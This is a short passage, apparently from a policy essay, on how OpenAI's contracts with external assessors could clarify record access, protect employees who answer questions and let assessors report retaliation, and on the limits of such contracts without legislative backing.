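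OpenAI's new contracts with assessors could reduce this uncertainty by specifying which records an assessor may see, who may answer questions, and how an employee can get a quick written ruling on a doubtful request. An employee who followed the procedure would have some protection, and the company could point to a definite breach if someone ignored it. The contracts could also let assessors speak to staff without a manager present and report any retaliation to the board. But unless a law such as the FRONTIER Act backed the contracts, OpenAI would still be free not to renew them.
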